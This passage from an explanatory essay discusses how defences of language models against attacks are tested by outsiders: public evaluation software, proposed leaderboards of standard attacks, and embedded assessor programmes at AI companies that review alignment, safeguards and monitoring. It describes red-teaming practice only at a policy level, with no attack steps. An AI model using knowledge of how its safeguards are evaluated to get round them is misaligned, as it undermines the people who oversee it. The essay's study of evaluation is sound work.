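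A public body can pay for this work without needing academic credit. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released parts of the software behind its evaluations, building on its Inspect toolkit. This arrangement is promising, though evaluators can still choose a weak attack even when the software is free.

Schwinn and colleagues also recommend public leaderboards, where every defence faces the same well-documented attacks. That would make results much easier to compare, but it could bring back the weakness of static tests, because developers would tune their defences to the listed attacks. Standard automatic attacks were strong enough to make a leaderboard informative for image classifiers, but one for language models would probably need regular new attacks and people paid to break the leading entries.

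Companies have started to give outsiders much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Their work covers the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems, and the arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

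This could fix several of the problems outsiders face. An assessor inside the company can find out which version of a system is under test, learn how its safeguards work and check whether a repair succeeded. But assessors still depend on the company for access, which may make them reluctant to publish an embarrassing result, and other researchers can't repeat tests that rely on confidential details. It is also too early to tell whether the programmes change which defences a company deploys. They cover only two companies' own systems, and not the much larger number of defences that academic researchers propose and nobody outside the original team tests.
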